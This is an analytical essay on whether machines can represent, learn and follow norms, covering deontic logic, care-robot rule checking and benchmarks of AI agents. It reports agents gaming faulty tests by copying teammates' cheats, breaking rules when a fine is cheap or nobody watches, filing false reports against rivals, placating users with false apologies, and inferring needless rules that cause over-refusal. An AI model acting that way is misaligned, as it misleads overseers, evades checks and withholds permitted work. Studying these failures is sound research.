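A machine that can break a norm also needs to represent what it should do afterwards. Suppose an AI agent manages a woman's email, and the following four sentences are true:

1. The agent ought not to delete mail.
2. It ought to be that if the agent does not delete mail, it does not report a deletion.
3. If the agent deletes mail, it ought to report a deletion.
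4. The agent deletes mail.

The second sentence rules out false reports. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because the agent has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such a set causes problems for the logic of obligation, even though the four sentences seem consistent.

In the best-known version, standard deontic logic, O*x* means that *x* ought to be the case. Something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. The derivation needs two axioms. Under axiom K, if it ought to be that *x* implies *y*, and *x* ought to be the case, then *y* ought to be the case. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Let *d* stand for "the agent deletes mail" and *r* for "the agent reports a deletion", and let ¬ mean "not" and → mean "if ... then". The most literal translation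 and its consequences are:

1. O¬*d*
2. O(¬*d* → ¬*r*)
3. *d* → O*r*
4. *d*
5. O¬*r* (from 1 and 2, by axiom K)
6. O*r* (from 3 and 4, by ordinary if-then reasoning)
7. ¬O¬*r* (from 6, by axiom D)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that reasoned this way could derive a duty to delete the rest of the mailbox. Giving up axiom D is not much better, because a single clash of duties then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*).

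Rewriting the third sentence instead as O(*d* → *r*), to match the form of the second, would give the agent no more reason to report the deletion than to conceal it. The first sentence alone implies both O(*d* → *r*) and O(*d* → ¬*r*).

A more promising repair makes the condition part of the duty. O(*r*/*d*) means that *r* ought to be the case given *d*. On an approach that McNamara and Prakken credit to Hansson and Lewis, this is true if *r* holds in all of the best outcomes in which *d* holds. For the email agent, the outcomes could rank as follows, from best to worst:

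1. It keeps the mail and reports nothing.
2. It deletes mail and reports it.
3. It keeps the mail but reports a deletion.
4. It deletes mail and reports nothing.

The agent ought not to delete any mail, because it keeps the mail in the best outcome overall. If it keeps the mail, it ought not to report a deletion, because keeping the mail without a report is better than keeping it with one. If it deletes mail, it ought to report the deletion, because deleting with a report is better than deleting without one. All three duties hold and remain consistent when the agent deletes something.

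In the repaired logic, the agent cannot derive a plain duty to report from O(*r*/*d*) and the fact of the deletion, because the best outcome overall still contains no report. The agent needs a further principle for when to give up on the best outcome and aim for the best one still available. Some logicians let the duty to report take effect once the breach is settled, meaning that nobody can now prevent it.

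If the agent has only planned to delete the mail, it should drop the plan rather than start drafting a report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which deciding to break a promise is enough to make apologising one's actual duty. People could then escape their obligations just by deciding to ignore them. The encyclopedia also distinguishes violating a duty from having it overridden. An agent that treated the rule against deleting mail as overridden would see nothing to apologise for.

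An agent's response to a signal of deviation depends on duties of this later kind. Once the mail is gone, the rule against deleting it doesn't cover what to tell the owner or whether to restore a backup, and the television rule in the lounge doesn't cover putting the old programme back. The second sentence is just as important, because objections can be wrong. If the owner complains about a missing message that is only in another folder, a sycophantic agent may placate them by apologising for deleting it. That apology breaks a duty because it reports a deletion that never happened.

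### Combining what people say about a norm

The logic starts from a given set of norms, but a machine that learns norms from people will receive conflicting accounts of them. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents a system that extracts norms from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. For each action and place, the system stores separately whether people consider the action obligatory, optional or forbidden, and how often they do it. It can therefore record that stealing is forbidden and that people sometimes steal.

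Suppose the care-home robot asks whether it may change the channel before lunch. The nurse's answer gives "forbidden" a support of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, since she might be mistaken. A resident's answer gives "forbidden" a support of 0.5 and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. When the two answers are combined, only the part that both leave uncommitted remains uncommitted. That part is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the combined support for "forbidden" is 0.8.

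A visitor then says that it's fine, which gives "permitted" a support of 0.3 and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. This conflicts with the earlier 0.8 for "forbidden", so the method discards the product of the two, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and rescales the remaining 0.76 to add up to 1. "Forbidden" had 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of that remainder, so its support is now 0.56 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.74. "Permitted" ends up with about 0.08, and about 0.18 stays uncommitted. The visitor has slightly lowered the robot's confidence in the rule, but "forbidden" still has far more support than "permitted".

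The uncommitted part distinguishes disagreement from ignorance. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, five sources give advice about eating on the bus. Two say it is optional, two say it is forbidden and one says it is obligatory. The system assigns about 0.47 each to "optional" and "forbidden", with almost nothing uncommitted. Before it received any advice, everything would have been uncommitted. A single probability of one half could not distinguish these two situations.

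Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed a norm or a habit and 135 that did neither. It found all 100, wrongly accepted four of the others, and correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. This is good evidence that the system can record what it is told and retrieve it. But the sentences were short, and the questions covered the same material as the training, so the result is weak evidence that the system could interpret a remark that leaves as much unsaid as the nurse's in the lounge.

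The method also has two weaknesses for learning norms. First, the order of the evidence makes no difference. If the home dropped the television rule in the spring, last year's warnings would count as much as this week's permission unless engineers gave older evidence less weight. Second, the method treats sources as independent, so if two residents had repeated what the nurse told them, the robot would count her opinion three times.

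### Rules that engineers can check

Engineers can also write the norms down and check them for mistakes before the machine interacts with people. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a five-stage process for doing this with the five kinds of norm, abbreviated to SLEEC. Developers list what the machine can sense and do, then work with lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn broad principles into rules. Software checks the rules for conflicts and gaps, engineers build them into the machine, and a final check establishes whether the design obeys them.

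Their main example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Respect for autonomy is too vague to program, so the developers chose a stand-in for it, namely whether the person agrees to a call for help. Each rule pairs an event with a response, sometimes with a time limit and an "unless" clause for exceptions. Three of the rules were roughly as follows:

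- At mealtime, remind the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call during that time.

Two checking tools found problems with these sensible-looking rules. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the second rule requires a call that the third forbids. The developers could resolve this by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. More seriously, an unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would never call for help for the people most likely to need it. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

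The toolkit that finds clashes like the one over the smoke alarm can also check a model of the robot's behaviour against the rules. In one design, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The toolkit produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when somebody fell, and took five minutes to call for help when the rules allowed four.

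Checks like these can expose errors before they cause an accident, but they work only on rules that somebody has written down. For instance, none of the three sample rules covers what the robot should do after it has called too late. Engineers could add a rule for late calls if the robot can detect that it has called late. The stand-ins are also imperfect, because an embarrassed or confused person may refuse help that they would want on reflection, and the robot would treat the refusal as an exercise of autonomy.

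Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that no list of rules can cover every situation, and that the people who write the rules may disagree about which value should come first. A user's customs may also be unknown until the robot is in their home. To adapt to those customs, the robot would have to notice signals about norms and change its behaviour without losing the guarantees the engineers established. If the developers cannot produce a workable set of rules, or cannot build a machine that obeys them, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a good outcome.

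It is also debatable how much the robot itself represents its rules. The finished rules act partly as guardrails that block the robot's actions while it runs. An engineer can read such a rule, find a conflict in it and explain it to a lawyer, but the robot may only obey the block. By Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' standard, a robot completely guaranteed to follow its rules would comply only implicitly, however carefully people had reasoned about them.

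### What language models know about norms, and how they act

Language models pick up many norms from their training text without anyone writing rules for them. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply these norms in open-ended conversations. It distinguishes norms between people from norms for how an AI system should treat its user. For example, guests in Egypt may leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host's generosity, so a model that advises a visitor to finish everything leads the visitor to break a norm between people. If the model is too blunt with a user who expects politeness, it breaks a norm for how it should treat its user.

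The researchers took their norms from NormAd, a collection of norms from many countries, and wrote 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts combined four purposes, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five kinds of situation. In some situations the user challenged the norm, in others the model had to apply it without a reminder, and in a control the norm was irrelevant. Each prompt had one version that named the country and one that did not. One language model then identified the norms that applied to each prompt, and another judged whether the answer broke them.

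Gemini 2 Flash broke norms between people in 22% of cases when the prompt did not name the country and 16% when it did. GPT-4o's rate was 15% in both conditions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 4% without the country and 7% with it. For norms about how to treat the user, the rates were 22–23% for Gemini, 11–12% for GPT-4o and 5–6% for Claude. All three models did better on the norms of Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than on those of China and South Korea.

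Naming the country clearly helped only Gemini, and only with norms between people. If the models had known the norms and lacked only the context, it should have helped all of them. This suggests that some norms were missing from the models, or that the country's name did not reliably lead the models to apply them. The evidence is weak, though, because Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt once, in May and June 2025, and had not checked the judging models against human experts. The models in the study are also well behind current ones. Naming a country is a crude way to specify a norm, because norms can differ even between families on the same street.

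Legal norms are easier to find in writing, and lawmakers and courts have procedures for settling what they mean. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Designers can aim to make the system follow legal rules. They can adapt the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, so that the system can interpret its own instructions. Or they can borrow legal structures, such as the law of agency, under which an agent must sometimes ask the person it works for what they want. Kolt and colleagues think law has an advantage over principles written by AI companies because, in democracies, it comes from public and accountable institutions. They see it as a minimum standard that other approaches should add to.

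Designers who want a machine to follow legal rules must still settle which rules apply and what counts as following them. If a Spanish care home uses a robot that a Californian company built and that runs partly on servers in Ireland, somebody has to determine whose law applies, and which areas of law. Designers also have to decide whether the robot should follow a rule's wording or its purpose, and whether probable compliance is enough or the maker must formally guarantee it.

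Kolt and colleagues also separate legal capability from legal compliance, and conclude that current AI systems are not generally designed to comply with the law. A model could do well on a bar exam and still make fraudulent claims in an advertisement. Most evaluations have measured how well AI systems perform legal tasks rather than their compliance. Tests of agents likewise usually score whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did so lawfully, according to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026).

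Newer tests measure compliance directly, and the results are poor. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents to scrape (automatically collect data from) 1,626 popular websites that explicitly prohibit it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs should leave alone. With neutral instructions, most agents complied with the prohibitions less than 5% of the time.

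Telling AI agents to follow rules does not ensure that they comply. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces that checked agents against the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Even when told to comply, the best model scored only 70%, and no model with openly available weights scored above 39%. A second study checked 16 models against their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 did something its maker forbids in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine of the models did so in most runs.

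The report concludes that neither instructions, statutes nor makers' policies bind the models' behaviour. That is too strong, since the results include a 2% violation rate. The scenarios were also adversarial, so the rates don't show how often agents break the law in ordinary work. But agents can apparently break rules without anyone trying to provoke them. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests for this with harmless requests that could lead an agent to act unlawfully in areas such as data protection and scientific integrity.

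### Telling a represented norm from a matched pattern

A machine's compliance rate does not prove whether it has a norm. A driver who speeds past a sign usually knows the limit, and a scraping agent may likewise hold the prohibition but give it little weight. A locked cabinet produces perfect compliance without representing any norm. Malle and colleagues argue that systems which learn only to behave as people do, or to avoid sanctions, do not learn norms. Such a system can identify the best action in a situation, but it cannot express why the action is best, or whether it reflects a norm, a habit or convenience. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it holds neither.

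Given these limits, an experimenter could change the norm while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the machine's behavior changes to match. Imperial and colleagues also measure over-refusal, in which agents avoid scraping that they should carry out. An agent that scraped every site, or none, would be ignoring the prohibitions, whatever its compliance rate. An agent that scraped only where the site allowed it would at least be using the information, and there would be stronger evidence that it represents the norm if it did the same for prohibitions in unfamiliar wording.

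An experimenter could test whether a machine represents a norm by separating what people do from what they demand. If most staff quietly change the channel before lunch but still object when others do it, a machine that copies behaviour will change the channel, whereas one that represents the norm should be able to report both the habit and the objection. A machine that holds two conflicting norms should be able to identify the clash before it acts, and its choice should change if people begin to demand one of the norms more strongly.

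Testers also need to examine the steps an agent takes. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a test that follows a group of agents through an entire task in which success and compliance conflict, because an agent may break required rules and still deliver a result that looks compliant. A record of the steps can show whether the agent consulted the rule before acting or justified its action afterwards. Even a good explanation is not enough, since a model can learn to recite a rule that does not affect its actions.

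The email agent could face all of these checks in one scenario. Its owner might forbid it to delete anything, then allow it to delete old newsletters, and later ask it to free up space when only personal letters remain. An agent that represents her rule should delete the newsletters but ask her about the letters. If a fault in the mail program then made it delete a letter anyway, it should classify the deletion as a breach and conclude that it must tell her. An agent that had only learned to leave mail alone might obey the initial ban, but it would have no basis for recognizing the later breach or concluding that it must report it.

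## Can a machine learn an unstated norm from other people's reactions?

The email agent's owner told it her rule, but nobody told the care-home robot about the television. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI agents will often face norms nobody has told them, as the robot did. They discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to decide what its advertisements may claim, whether to raise prices during a shortage, and whether to hire someone with a criminal record for the warehouse.

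No set of instructions could cover all these decisions. Human employees fill the gaps in their instructions by following the norms and laws around them. But norms and laws have gaps too, because a rule general enough to be useful leaves open how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. The agent therefore has to predict, when it acts, how the people around it would classify the action. Wynn and colleagues add that norms are very numerous and often arbitrary, and that they change too fast for a model's training to keep up.

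This shows that written rules are not enough, but an agent does not necessarily have to start from nothing. Care homes resemble one another, so a model trained on descriptions of hundreds of them could probably predict many of the norms in the next one. It needs people's reactions mainly for norms that are specific to one place or have recently changed.

### Normative competence

The essay also mathematically defines normative competence, the ability to learn from sanctions. θ stands for everything a newcomer would want to know about a community: which actions it classes as permissible, how its members respond to breaches, and how they behave as a result. The newcomer starts with a guess about θ and revises it as people react. It is ε-competent if, across the range of communities it might enter, its success at its goals, minus any losses from sanctions, is within ε of what an agent that knew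 θ from the start would achieve.

An agent that has memorised one community's norms is not competent in this sense, because it would do badly in another. ε cannot always be zero, because even a perfect learner must commit one breach if breaking a rule is the only way to discover it.

Learning a norm is easier when a community has what the essay calls a classification institution, meaning whatever settles which acts its members will treat as punishable. In a small band of foragers, informal talk may be enough. Larger groups disagree more and need an identifiable body such as a court. People will coordinate their punishment on its decisions only if these are reasonably stable, clear, general and neutral.

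Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want similar institutions that AI agents could consult. Citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels would write the standards, supply worked examples, and answer agents' questions as they came up. For example, if a local politician urged a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who had opposed her re-election, the retailers' trade association could have a standard instructing the agent to ignore political pressure. The care home could do something similar with a residents' committee reachable by telephone. But people would have to set these bodies up, and most lounges will never have one.

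### Avoiding blame and avoiding blameworthiness

A robot could be very competent by this definition and still be a nuisance. It might learn when the nurse does her rounds and put the snooker on whenever she is upstairs. It would have learned to avoid punishment without caring about the norm.

The essay accepts this objection and turns to the economist and philosopher Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person imagines an "impartial spectator", a fair-minded and well-informed observer who judges the person's conduct by the community's standards. Someone who is guided by this spectator wants to avoid being "the natural and proper object of blame", even when nobody will blame them.

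Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore distinguish competence from compliance, which means following the community's classifications even when a breach would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the community's settled pattern of behaviour would involve, giving later acts less weight. The measure includes acts that nobody notices, so the robot that waits for the nurse to go upstairs would score badly.

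Low sanction regret shows that an agent follows the norm, but not why. A robot that wrongly believed every room had a camera would behave perfectly out of caution. The measure also takes the community's classifications as given, so an agent would lower its regret by following a vile norm that the community accepts. Smith's spectator, by contrast, is fair-minded, which leaves some room to criticise the community's judgments. McGeer's account of responsibility requires this, since she expects a responsible agent to dispute some of the criticism it receives.

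*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models treat a sanction as a reason to comply or as a price. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified one would fill for $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time and the other two usually did. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, with smaller falls in five other models. The remaining five still complied every time.

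A fine can have the same effect on people. Okamoto and colleagues cite a well-known study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. The five steadfast models behaved more like compliant agents than merely competent ones, at least under this pressure. But the experimenters had told every model the rule, so the result concerns what models do with a norm they already have.

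Sanctions also can't teach an agent that has nothing to lose. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) say that agents can maintain a norm among themselves only if each has a stake that the others can affect. They define a stake as something the agent acts as if it cares about, and deliberately leave open whether it really does. This is enough for an experiment on learning, though not for anyone who thinks responsibility requires feeling. In most such experiments, the researchers create the stake by telling the model that it will lose points or miss out on help.

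### How much one reaction shows

Suppose a robot has just started work in a café. It assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about the regulars: they have a norm against sitting in the red chairs (0.4), a norm of ordering before sitting down (0.4), or no norm about seats (0.2). A man who has already ordered then sits in a red chair, and people tut at him.

If red chairs are off limits, the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that people would tut at this. Under either of the other hypotheses, he has done nothing wrong, and the robot estimates only a 0.05 probability that somebody would tut for an unrelated reason. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.36, 0.02 and 0.01, then divides each result by their total of 0.39. The probability that red chairs are off limits rises to 0.92.

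Over the next hour, three more customers order, sit in red chairs, and get no reaction. If the norm exists and people punish nine breaches in ten, the chance that all three go unpunished is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If there is no such norm, the chance that none of the three gets a reaction is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The norm had looked nearly certain, but its probability falls to about 0.01.

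| | No red chairs | Order before sitting | No norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After one sanction | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After three unpunished uses of a red chair | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The robot learned more from the quiet hour than from the tutting only because it assumed strict enforcement. If the regulars are easy-going and punish three breaches in ten, the same calculation gives the red-chair hypothesis a probability of 0.80 after the sanction and about 0.62 after the three quiet sittings. A learner therefore has to estimate how reliably people react as well as what they react to. Language models may be poor at this. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that they predict more anger and less tolerance of breaches than people would meet in their own social networks. A café robot with that bias would treat silence as stronger evidence against a norm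 than it is, and might abandon a real norm that people enforced only occasionally.

Bayes' rule also can't add a hypothesis that the robot never considered. Perhaps the reaction was to the man's hat. The robot would then have been wrong to put so much weight on the chair, and updating its three hypotheses would never lead it to consider the hat.

### A community with a hidden norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far, puts a model into a simulated community that enforces one hidden norm. The world is a grid laid out as a café, with a counter, chairs and three doors. Between six and ten agents in orange, green or blue shirts move around it one square at a time. The model has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Any agent can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks that agent for one step.

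The researchers wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training. They fall into four families:

- **Access:** 12 norms about where agents may go, such as leaving only by the left door.
- **Procedure:** 11 norms about how or when to move, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination:** 16 norms about the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag.
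- **Allocation:** 11 norms about who gets what, such as a separate seating area for each shirt colour.

Each model had 200 steps to learn the norm. At every step it saw the scene, chose a move, and wrote down its current belief about the norm. The researchers then froze its final belief and tested it in three new episodes in the same café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. They arranged every test so that the shortest route to the goal broke the norm. A model scored a joint success only if it finished its task without breaching the norm.

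Claude Opus 5 did best, with a joint success rate of 55.3% in the café and 51.3% elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% and 40.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0% and 16.7%. Four small open models scored between 0% and 4%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the tasks themselves were easy for it. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. That difference is close to a direct measurement of ε, and it shows that the model mostly had trouble discovering the norm, not following it. A care home that can state its house rules to a robot should therefore do so.

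The two best models did better on different kinds of norms. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the tests on queues and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but on allocation GPT-5.6 Sol led by 48% to 30%. This suggests that normative competence is not a single general skill, though with 11 to 16 norms in each family, some of the variation may be luck.

The 88.0% figure for people reflects the best performance on each norm rather than typical performance. Li and colleagues gave each of 50 participants two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, whereas each model had one learning period per norm. The researchers wanted to establish only that people can solve the tasks. These data cannot show whether Opus 5 is better or worse than the average newcomer.

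The models' recorded beliefs help explain their scores. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although they kept breaking the norm and seeing sanctions. Their beliefs became more accurate mainly after they were penalised themselves, less after another agent was, and hardly at all after they watched others behave acceptably. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with learning from their own mistakes.

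In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Between steps 40 and 96 it watched other agents make 173 moves that broke this rule without any penalty, but it kept the belief until it was penalised itself. Sanctions in this world never fail, so a single one of those moves could have refuted the rule. Even a learner who thought that the community punished only one breach in ten should have given up the belief, because the chance of 173 independent breaches all going unpunished would be 0.9^173, or about one in 80 million.

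The set-up may exaggerate the models' self-centredness a little. A model could see everybody's red crosses in the picture, but the prompt also pointed out the model's own sanctions in words. Its memory covered only the last ten steps and a few earlier sanctions, so older examples of acceptable behaviour dropped out. Forgetting does not explain the 173 moves, however, because about three occurred per step, so roughly thirty would have been in the model's memory at any time.

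Models also inferred too many rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules for a community that had one. For a norm about a queue that bends to the left, it correctly described the queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Of all its final rules, 43% had no basis in the norm, and another 29% only restated its instructions. Such extra rules may not affect the results of a test that counts only breaches of the real norm, but in a care home they could make a robot refuse to cross a hall because someone once frowned there.

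Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training the model both to choose acceptable actions and to judge other agents' actions worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 test episodes). Training on either task alone gave 2% or less. Even the trained model almost never revised its beliefs after watching others. The experiment used one small model, so it is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a large one.

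### Habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer who watches others will see many regularities that are not norms. Two nurses may hum while they work, but a robot that started humming too would have mistaken a habit for a norm, even if no one objected. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can tell norms from other regularities.

In one experiment, a newcomer joins two established agents who debate difficult exam questions. The newcomer answers better if it can read the agents' reasoning, but they share that reasoning only if its message follows a hidden norm. Otherwise they withhold it as a sanction and reply "No response." The newcomer can't tell from this reply which feature of its message was at fault. It mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions. The 48 norms include using a tick symbol, keeping a message under 50 words, and replacing "and" with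 the invented word "drendal".

A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. They then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to rewrite the newcomer's message before it went out. They compared four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble the established agents' messages, without stating any rule.
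- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in words, then applies the description.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that the group accepted with messages that met silence.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a running estimate of what each of the other agents believes and expects.

All four designs helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit had the best average, following the norm about 61% of the time, although it is the only design that doesn't involve inferring the norm. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. Inserting a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule "begin with *gramblix*" 62% of the time and the rule "begin with *zorbax*" less than 2% of the time. This result is especially hard to reconcile with an understanding of the norm, because the two rules differ only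 in the nonsense word.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that had no effect on who got a reply. The newcomer copied these too, and modules that followed the real norm better tended to copy more of the habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module identified this norm but also listed a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

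Copying everything can be sensible for someone who does not know which habit matters, as long as copying has little downside. Developmental psychologists find that children do it too, partly because they take an adult's pointless-looking action to be the proper way of doing things, but that they copy less when doing so has a downside. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet, but the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the purpose.

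Direct Edit and Infer + Edit had little chance of doing better, because they learn only from messages that follow the norm, never from sanctions. They could rule out a habit only if the messages showed that one of the established agents lacked it. The two designs that do use sanctions are a fairer test, and they still copied habits, though somewhat less.

Li and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents a meaningless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

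The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted breaches of the real norm, so a model that copied the pauses could still get a perfect score. They also tested a much stronger model on norms it had already mastered, with one habit at a time and a red X on the exact move that prompted it. Wynn and colleagues counted the copying itself. They used mostly smaller models and several habits at once, and the reaction was a silence that could be about any part of the message. GPT-5.6 Sol slipped on two norms, both about a forbidden door, and the habit interfered in at least one case, where the model mistook the pauses for a system of queueing and giving way. Opus 5's beliefs included unfounded rules, which also suggests that strong models overinterpret what they see, though less disastrously than small ones.

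### Sanctions that fail to deter, and sanctions that mislead

In the cases discussed so far, the sanctions were honest and the learner had every reason to respect them. Neither condition is guaranteed among AI agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens to a norm agents already know when they see a teammate break it.

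Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could open a shared record and see that a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check and been labelled "accepted".

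In the café example's terms, an accepted cheat is an unpunished breach. An agent that saw one had some reason to conclude that nobody enforced the rule, so it may have reasoned soundly even though it complied poorly. Rejected cheats are more revealing because they are evidence that the rule was enforced. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

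Vaid suggests that agents may have copied rejected cheats because these still showed how to pass the faulty test, regardless of the label. Honest warnings worked better if they came early. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. The main model in these experiments was GPT-5.6 Luna. The problem does not affect every model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

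Sanctions can also punish someone who broke no norm. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with businesses that flout the law. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) show how this can go wrong. They simulated agents that compete to market products, win chatbot users or catch fish, under stated norms. Any agent could report another for a breach, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused from the simulation.

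Half of the agents used a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing or fishing. These agents broke the norms more often, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they filed false reports against their competitors. Honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the misaligned agents reported mostly real breaches, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

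Ye and Steinhardt had the most consistent success with a system that tracks how reliable each reporter has been. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + ... + *f*)),

where *k* sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. Everyone starts at 2/3. With *k* = 3, an agent with two confirmed reports and two false ones falls to 4/14, or about 0.29. If both kinds of report counted equally and the penalty did not grow, it would still have 4/7, or about 0.57. A low reputation means that the platform largely ignores an agent's reports unless others support them. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and opponent.

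It is meant for platforms that decide whom to remove, but a newcomer learning a norm has much the same need. Suppose the person who tutted in the café tuts at almost everybody, and would have tutted with probability 0.6 even if red chairs were fine. That one tut would then raise the probability of the red-chair hypothesis only from 0.4 to 0.5, not to 0.92.

### What would settle the question

The best model in NormGym learned enough to succeed in just over half of the tests. The conditions were much easier than in a lounge because the norm never changed, the sanctions were immediate and public, and nobody sanctioned an innocent agent. The result is good evidence that a machine can learn some unstated norms from reactions, but it doesn't yet show that one could learn the television rule from a frown and a remark.

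A decisive experiment would put copies of the same machine into groups of people who enforce opposite norms. If each copy came to follow its own group's norm, the people's reactions, rather than prior knowledge, would explain the difference. Anagnou and Salge propose a similar check for whole groups of agents, running the same system many times to see whether it settles on different norms. The experimenters would also have to count copied habits separately from breaches, include some people who object without good reason, and drop the norm halfway through to see how long the machine takes to adjust. Ordinary people should take the same test, with both their average and best scores reported.

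Testing for compliance also requires comparing what a robot does when nobody can see a breach with what it does when everyone can see one but no longer minds. A robot that puts snooker on the television as soon as the nurse goes upstairs has learned only when she is likely to object. If it waits until the residents have begun watching sport in the mornings without complaint, it has followed the norm for as long as the norm existed.

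## Does a machine notice an objection and stop?

A robot equipped with the television rule may still break it, so how it responds to objections matters. Suppose the care-home robot is clearing away cups and has just put the snooker on when the nurse says, "Don't do that." The robot could fail to turn the snooker off for three reasons. It might not detect the remark, perhaps because its software holds new messages until the current task is finished. It might detect the remark but apply it to the wrong action, leaving the cups alone while the snooker plays. Or it might interpret the remark correctly but carry on because it gives more weight to the resident who asked for the snooker.

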